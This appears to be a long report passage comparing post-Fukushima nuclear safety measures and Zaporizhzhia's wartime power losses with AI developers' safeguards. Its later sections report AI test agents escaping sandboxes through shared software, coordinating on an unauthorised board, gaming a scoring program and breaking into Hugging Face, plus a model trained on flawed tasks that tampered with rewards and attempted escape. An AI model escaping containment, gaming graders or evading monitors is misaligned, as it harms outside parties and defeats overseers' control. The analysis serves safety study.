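| Staff five times as likely to make a mistake with FLEX | 19 in 10,000 |
| Staff five times less likely to make a mistake with FLEX | 5.8 in 10,000 |
| No help from FLEX when only the larger of two steam-driven pumps works | 17 in 10,000 |

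FLEX reduced the estimated risk by about a factor of ten, from roughly 1 in 130 to 1 in 1,250. Most of this reduction remains even under the most pessimistic assumptions about the machines or the staff. The claim in NRC slides that FLEX "demonstrated a significant safety benefit" in this type of event goes too far, because nobody connected a pump or a generator, and the staff error rates were placeholders that the model's developers had judged reasonable.

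About a third of the remaining risk came from one sequence, in which both diesel generators and both steam-driven pumps fail and nobody restores power within 30 minutes. Staff would need longer than that to connect portable equipment, so only installed equipment can help, as at Olkiluoto.

In 2021 the NRC sent other operators a notice explaining how to reduce the danger from debris, for example with a bypass around a clogged strainer or a generator that does not need river water. The staff had checked eight other plants and found the added risk too small for immediate action, and such a notice cannot impose requirements. Duane Arnold did not restart before its planned closure in October 2020, because the storm had also brought down its cooling towers and the owner judged that it was not feasible to repair them in time.

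### Zaporizhzhia: 28 losses of outside power

The Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, has six pressurised-water reactors. Russian forces have controlled it since early March 2022. Before the war it had ten outside power lines, according to the IAEA's *Update 343*, but by November 2026 it depended on one.

Loss of the grid is part of a plant's design basis, and Zaporizhzhia had 20 fixed emergency diesel generators for it, but the designers had no reason to expect so many losses or such long ones. The outage that began on 23 September 2025 was the tenth of the war (AFP, *Major outage ended at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant*, 2025), and the one that began on 25 November 2026 was the twenty-eighth (World Nuclear News, *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs*, 2026). The plant lost outside power ten times in the first 43 months of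 the war and 18 times in the next 14, a monthly rate more than five times as high.

The outages also differ greatly in length. The shortest in the table comes from *Ukraine*, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's log of events at the country's plants.

| Start of outage | Length | Situation at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2025 | 30 days | The longest outage of the war up to then |
| 16 April 2026 | More than two hours | The diesel generators covered the gap |
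| 20 August 2026 | More than 11 days | The IAEA warned of a possible station blackout in about ten days |
| 25 November 2026 | At least 10 days | Staff stopped pumps and heating to save fuel |

European plants typically had enough diesel on site for three to eight days when regulators reviewed them in 2012, so outages of ten days or a month are much longer than most plants prepared for.

The condition of the reactors made these outages much less dangerous. All six have been in cold shutdown since April 2024, with the water around the fuel below boiling point and the fuel producing a small fraction of its original heat. UN News (2025) reported the IAEA's judgement that the danger would have been greater if the plant had still been generating electricity. The fuel could still eventually melt if the plant lost all power.

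### What the post-Fukushima generators did

Ukraine carried out its own version of the European stress tests after an order of June 2011. The regulator, SNRIU, says in its *National Report on Stress Test Results of Ukrainian NPP* that operators had to analyse earthquakes, floods, fires, tornadoes, extreme temperatures, heavy precipitation, strong winds and combinations of these. They also had to analyse the loss of power or the heat sink and the management of severe accidents. The list does not include armed attack, which the EU had also excluded from its tests.

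In response to Fukushima, Ukraine installed six mobile diesel generators at Zaporizhzhia. The IAEA later reported that four were connected to reactor units and that the other two were in use outside the site. The plant had also bought three new ones, which stood beside the turbine buildings but were not yet connected. IAEA experts watched a test of one of the new generators.

The fixed generators supplied the power in the outages for which the IAEA describes the source, starting with those of 8 and 12 October 2022. The mobile generators have been a reserve in case the fixed ones fail. Even unused, they make a total blackout less likely, but the war has not shown whether staff could connect them quickly under fire. Staff can tow portable equipment to a damaged reactor, but the absence of the two units shows that others can also tow it away.

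The fixed generators survived because no flood or shelling hit them all at once. They duplicate one another but share a fuel supply, and its loss became the common cause of failure that could stop them all.

### Losing the river after the dam broke

In June 2023 the destruction of the Kakhovka dam, downstream of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, drained the reservoir beside the plant. The plant has a separate cooling pond, whose level has been falling ever since. French planners had considered the flooding that a dam collapse upstream of a plant could cause, but not the loss of water from a collapse downstream.

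A requirement to cope with the loss of the ultimate heat sink from any cause would have covered this event, but a list of hazards that included only upstream dams would not. Operators analysed that loss in the Ukrainian tests, although public reports do not show how much the analysis helped the staff in 2023.

Groundwater wells on the site now supply cooling water for the safety systems that protect the cores and the used fuel. The plant also built a small dam to isolate one channel from the falling pond. According to the IAEA's *Update 311*, the dam should keep the channel at about 14 metres, 2 metres above the level at which the pumps for other equipment, such as the main transformers, would stop working. After Fukushima, France required a similar last-resort water source for each reactor.

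The reservoir drained slowly and the reactors needed little cooling, so staff had months to find another source of water. A plant at full power that suddenly lost its heat sink would have had to rely on equipment already installed.

### Fuel, staff and repairs

The diesel shortage has probably been the most serious weakness. The last regular delivery to the plant's off-site fuel store before the August 2026 outage came in March, and another planned for May was postponed because of military activity. On 27 and 28 August, IAEA experts watched trucks bring several dozen tonnes to the plant from two places nearby. Russia's state news agency quoted the plant's operators as saying they had enough fuel but could not replenish it because of shelling on the access roads. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that without more fuel or a power line the plant could face a station blackout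 within about ten days, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern over diesel supply for Zaporizhzhia generators* (2026) reported.

In August staff began raising the water level in all six used-fuel pools to allow more time before the fuel would be uncovered if cooling stopped. In November four generators started automatically, and staff later stopped two of them. To reduce power demand, they also turned off the on-site heating and all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors, leaving only the fuel-pool pumps at Units 1 and 6 running. Coolant temperatures stayed within limits but rose slowly, so staff would have to restart the heat-removal pumps from time to time.

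This saved a great deal of fuel. A stock that lasts two generators ten days would last seven, the number running in August, less than three days with the same load on each. But the method works only when there is very little decay heat, so it would not work at a reactor that had shut down an hour earlier.

American plans for portable equipment assume that outside suppliers can deliver fuel steadily from the third day. At Zaporizhzhia, suppliers have to cross or approach a front line. The Kyiv Independent's *Energoatom provides Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant with urgently needed spare parts* (2022) reports that a convoy of 25 trucks carrying spare parts and diesel passed through Russian checkpoints in September 2022. On 1 December 2026 the plant told the IAEA that it had received 100 tonnes of diesel, reportedly the first delivery since March. The IAEA has offered to escort convoys and monitor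 how the plant uses the fuel.

The planners had also assumed that everyone on shift would be available and that nobody would attack them. Extra pumps do not make up for a crew that cannot come to work safely. Drones injured two plant workers near the cooling pond in August 2026. *Localized ceasefire in effect for crucial Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant repairs* reports that drone strikes killed workers on 30 October and 9 November.

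Russian occupation has also separated Zaporizhzhia from Ukraine's regulator, which would normally supervise it. The IAEA has stationed experts at the plant since 2022. They provide independent information but cannot enforce rules. UNN's *The occupied Zaporizhzhia NPP has been operating solely on generators* reports that the experts had been unable to visit the off-site fuel store since March 2025.

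No equipment at the plant could repair a power line on the other side of the front. Crews could work safely only if both armies agreed to stop fighting nearby, so the IAEA negotiated a series of local ceasefires. It took weeks of negotiation to end the 30-day outage of 2025. The ninth ceasefire took effect on 5 December 2026, and Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026) reported that crews had completed crucial repairs. The ceasefires were improvised and had not been practiced in any stress test, but they did more to restore outside power than anything bought after 2011.

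Fighting can also affect plants that nobody has occupied. On 14 March 2026 an attack on a substation disconnected the closed Chornobyl plant from one of its power lines for nearly 24 hours. The site kept another source of outside power, but the disturbance started its diesel generators, which staff turned off after 15 minutes. Attackers can cut a plant's grid power without approaching it, because its grid connections pass through substations far outside its fences.

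### Why the cases support only limited conclusions

Testing whether a revision worked would require comparing plants that had the new equipment with similar plants that lacked it during the same event. The closest example on record is Tokai 2 in 2011, which had one sealed and one unsealed pump pit. None of the later cases allows such a comparison. Hunter's estimate for the case without FLEX is a calculated substitute, and its accuracy depends on the model.

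Zaporizhzhia avoided a station blackout in all 28 of its outages. Even if these had been independent trials, the chance of a blackout in each could have been as high as about 11% (3/28) at 95% confidence. They provide less evidence than that, because each involved the same generators, staff and fuel supply. Repeated use also wears the generators, so past success may overstate their future reliability. All 28 outages tested the fixed generators more than those added after Fukushima.

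A proper statistical test would require an unacceptable number of accidents. Suppose a revision halved the chance that a station blackout damages the fuel, from 10% to 5%. Detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards would take more than 400 blackouts at plants with the new equipment and as many at plants without it.

Near misses are more common. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the calculated chance of core damage is at least about one in a million. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2020 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2021) lists seven in 2020. Precursors help identify weak points, such as the strainers at Duane Arnold. But each calculated risk depends mostly on assumptions about failures that did not happen, so precursors cannot independently confirm those assumptions.

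Prevented accidents are even harder to count. In 2017 the French regulator shut the Tricastin plant until EDF had reinforced its canal dyke. No extreme earthquake has struck the site since, so nobody knows whether the old dyke would have failed or the reinforced one would hold. The order led to a few months of lost electricity, but it may have prevented a flood and a long blackout at four reactors.

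## What the nuclear record suggests for AI safeguard requirements

The companies that build the most capable AI models also prepare for a limited set of named dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor. The agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not prepared for such an accident, and it changed many of its safeguards within weeks. Its rival Anthropic did the same after accidents of its own.

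### Lists of named dangers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. Like a design-basis flood level, the threshold determines how much protection the developer must provide.

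Under OpenAI's safety framework, a danger counts only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible, The Decoder reported. OpenAI cannot set a threshold for something it cannot measure, but requiring measurability also excludes dangers that nobody has yet learned to measure. OpenAI puts less understood dangers into a separate research category. In 2025 it stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The blogger thezvi found the company's reasons entirely unpersuasive (*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*).

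European rules led to a different list. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document explaining how it meets the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models and a Californian law. According to Aesop Academy (2026), the document covers cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's other list, which applies to the same models, does not include manipulation.

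Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do. The 2026 version no longer requires the company to guarantee in advance that its safeguards are adequate, according to Security Careers Help's *Anthropic abandons core AI safety promise*, which draws on reporting by *Time*. Anthropic now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and will delay development only if it considers itself the leader and the risk of catastrophe significant. A nuclear operator's flood protection must be adequate regardless of how well its competitors protect their plants.

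### An accident during a safety test

The July accident happened while OpenAI was measuring how well several models, running with reduced safeguards, could attack computer systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal-only research model. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, examined what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200. Each ran in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but they communicated on an unauthorised message board. The agents spent days working out how to make the scoring program accept cheats.

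Cybersecurity was on OpenAI's list, just as floods were in the design basis at Blayais. But the French formula omitted waves, and OpenAI's preparations had a similar gap. OpenAI had concentrated on models it was about to release, whereas this accident happened inside the company, during a test of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the May document, applies to models in internal use only "in some cases". In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its security work that spring had also missed evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran.

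The sandboxes were separate but relied on the same supporting software, which the agents used to communicate with each other and escape. This shared dependency limited the sandboxes' independence, just as placing diesel generators in one basement exposes them all to the same flood.

There were earlier warnings. Agents first wrote an unauthorised file to the shared software on 20 April, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that two employees had told executives months before the accident that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

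OpenAI's first repair addressed one specific hazard. On 5 July, staff noticed unusual activity after the shared software failed. They rebuilt the software overnight and closed the weakness that had given agents administrator rights. Later attempts to gain those rights failed. But even without them, the agents reached the internet again within two days and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

### Sorting the measures

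One way to sort the measures is to imagine that the next accident has a different cause, such as a thief stealing an employee's password or a model quietly putting faults into code it writes for the company. The measures in the table come from OpenAI's technical report, Anthropic's post and the guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September.

| Measure | Company | Would it help if the cause were different? |
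|---|---|---|
| Check that every test task has a solution | Anthropic, for outside testers | No, because it removes only one motive for cheating |
| Train models against the behaviour seen in July | OpenAI | Hardly |
| Isolate or replace shared software | OpenAI | Only if the next route is similar |
| Cut high-risk research work off from the internet | OpenAI | Yes, for harm that travels over the network |
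| Monitor models' reasoning and actions | Both | Partly, for behaviour that the monitors recognise |
| Use the company's own models to attack its sandboxes | Both | Yes, for weaknesses in containment that nobody has listed |
| Be able to halt any type of test across the company | OpenAI | Yes |
| Pause training automatically if nobody answers an urgent alarm | OpenAI | Yes |
| Halt every training run whose safety argument a new flaw undermines | OpenAI | Yes |

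The last three measures resemble FLEX because staff can use them without knowing why the model is misbehaving. They were also among the least finished. In August, OpenAI was still developing the tools to halt tests, and it was still introducing the September guidelines when it published them.

Monitoring, like the response to a blackout, depends on acting in time. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. In July the agents were running code on an outside company's system about 32 hours after they regained internet access, and they entered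 Hugging Face's systems after a little over three days. A one-hour response would have been fast enough, but future agents may work faster. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious action before it runs, so it does not depend on how quickly staff respond.

OpenAI calculated that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but it tests the monitoring only against a past event, like checking a new dyke against last year's flood. In September an agent got through a gap in the internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The barrier had failed again after weeks of strengthening, but OpenAI was still able to respond by pausing the training of its most capable models.

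A narrow repair, such as fixing faulty training tasks, may prevent several kinds of failure at once. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks, and some tasks accidentally reward cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks of this kind. In simulations, the model tried to escape from its sandbox, attacked outside systems, tampered with its own rewards and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's released models did not behave nearly as badly in the cybersecurity simulations. The experiment does not show how much faulty tasks contributed to the real accidents, and Anthropic warned that future accidents might have other causes.

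### Borrowing the safety case

AI researchers have borrowed the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues divided the possible arguments into four groups, including arguments that the system is completely unable to cause a catastrophe and arguments that rely on strong controls.

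The argument from inability resembles the American rule for "dry" sites, which lets a plant above its design-basis flood level skip further flood planning. The rule saves a great deal of work as long as the flood estimate is right. An estimate of what an AI model can do may be wrong as soon as somebody gives the model better tools, more time or other agents to work with.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticised how AI researchers had understood the practice of safety-critical industries. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

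The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* reported that David Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework, resigned from OpenAI and argued in October 2026 that advanced AI needs safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation. He wanted backup systems to catch human errors. But The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reported that he thought laws and regulations would not be enough without a change of culture.

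The data fraud at Hamaoka illustrates a weakness of any safety case, because the regulator saw only the 20 earthquake waves that the operator chose to submit. OpenAI's guidelines address this in several ways, as described by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

- Another member of staff writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must answer it.
- The company keeps records of what its agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
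- Auditors receive enough access to check the argument.
- Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and each can veto the run alone.

The leaders with a veto all work for OpenAI, so the records and the auditors are the more important protection, provided the auditors are independent and can see the evidence the authors left out.

### Where the comparison is weakest

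Flood engineers have decades of measurements, though too few for a 1,000-year estimate. AI developers have some incident counts, and METR has documented dozens of cases across the major companies, but the incident rate depends heavily on the conditions. In OpenAI's test, the 198 of 898 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of those the agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Running the model with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A frequency measured in one setting is therefore little use in another, and a benchmark like Europe's 10,000-year one is not yet possible.

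A river also does not search for gaps in a dyke. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through a barrier. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000)¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. The effect of adding an equally strong second barrier depends on whether the agents can communicate:

| Protection | Chance that at least one agent gets out |
|---|---|
| One barrier | 70% |
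| Two barriers, with each agent working alone | 0.1% |
| Two barriers, with agents sharing what they find | 49% |

In the last case, once one agent has passed the first barrier, all 1,200 can try the second. The figures are illustrative, but they show why defence in depth is weaker against cooperating agents than against water, and why preventing agents from communicating may help more than adding another barrier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company testing its defences by having teams of its strongest models try to contact agents they should be isolated from.

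The protected system changes too. A nuclear plant stays much the same between ten-yearly reviews, but developers may replace an AI model within months. In July 2026 OpenAI paused a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company turned these failures into new tests and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in use. This is good evidence that incident-specific revision works, but such revision happens only after a failure. A new model can also weaken an existing protection. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*.

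The most serious difference seems to be that AI developers have no agreed list of functions that must be preserved. Nuclear engineers can prepare for an accident of unknown cause because they know what must continue: stopping the chain reaction, cooling the fuel and containing the radioactive material. OpenAI organises its protections into layers such as sandboxing, monitoring and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* groups its goals under security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Both lists name kinds of work, but do not specify what must remain possible when some of that work has failed.

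A first list of functions might include monitoring what a system is doing, limiting what it can reach, stopping it and undoing its effects. Developers already have some ability to do the last of these. In February 2026, after noticing signs of cheating, Anthropic discarded three days of a model's training and resumed from an earlier version.

A developer can stop an AI test more easily than an operator can shut down a reactor, because a reactor still needs cooling after shutdown. This advantage disappears if somebody copies the model to computers outside the developer's control, or if customers depend on it for essential services.

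### Assuming that a safeguard has failed

The European stress tests assumed the loss of power and cooling regardless of how likely it was, so the objections about frequency and adaptation do not apply to their method. An AI developer could likewise assume that its own safeguards had failed.

| Assumed failure | What the developer would have to show |
|---|---|
| An agent escapes from its sandbox | Staff would notice and stop it before it harmed anyone outside |
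| Monitors cannot interpret the model's reasoning | Records of its actions would still reveal the problem |
| Nobody answers the alarm | The run would stop by itself |
| The model deliberately hides what it is doing | Limits on its access would still hold |
| Somebody has copied the model | Nothing the developer controls may be enough |

The last row describes a cliff edge, because the developer can no longer stop the model. An exercise like this would direct more effort towards preventing theft by any method.

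Neither company appears to oppose the principle. OpenAI now designs its research systems on the assumption that attackers may compromise any single part, and Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of protection during the tests that went wrong. The resistance is more likely to be about delay. OpenAI kept many research projects paused until it had moved them to safer systems, and said the work had significantly delayed its research.

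### Reviewing the list of dangers

Scheduled review also remains justified despite the objections, but ten years between reviews would be far too long. OpenAI's April 2025 framework was 16 months old when the company said it was rewriting it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the content dated from 2023. OpenAI said the accident was not the only reason for its new measures, but the framework might have changed less without the accident.

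Some review schedules already exist. OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Californian law requires large developers to publish a framework on catastrophic risks every year. Neither duty necessarily leads a company to look for dangers it has missed, since it can publish the same list again. A review before each major training run would fit the pace of change better, and OpenAI's September guidelines come close by requiring a safety case before a run starts or continues.

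The reviewers also need time and independence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which the company disputes.

### Power to require changes

Changing AI systems already in use is technically easier than adding pumps to a plant from the 1980s. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, and required every repaired task to pass a new certification. EDF, by contrast, needed nine years to install its last-resort diesel generators.

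It is harder to say who can order such a change. OpenAI's internal safety group makes recommendations to its leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These bodies may be conscientious, but Japan's experience with a nuclear regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power is a reason to want an AI regulator outside the company.

Investigations have the same problem. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), although OpenAI's own timeline begins in April. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three investigators spent a total of six days at the company. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*,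 wanted investigators to have the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have, by law if necessary. METR had already urged companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Anthropic has also called for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development across the industry. The Trump administration and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, oppose a slowdown. They could accept inspections and still oppose a slowdown without contradicting themselves, but an outside authority that could require changes would sometimes have to stop a company's work until it had made them.

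OpenAI prefers to make part of the judgement itself. In a September 2026 policy statement, it promised to slow or stop systems that it could not sufficiently safeguard. It has done so several times, which counts in its favour. It also defends releasing models step by step and correcting problems as they appear, the approach that Robinson criticised.

A law could also give a regulator this power but make it hard to use. Under the American backfitting test, a requirement gets little credit if operators already meet it voluntarily. An AI regulator bound by the same test might be unable to require the safeguards that AI companies adopted in 2026, and the companies could later drop them, as Anthropic dropped its guarantee.
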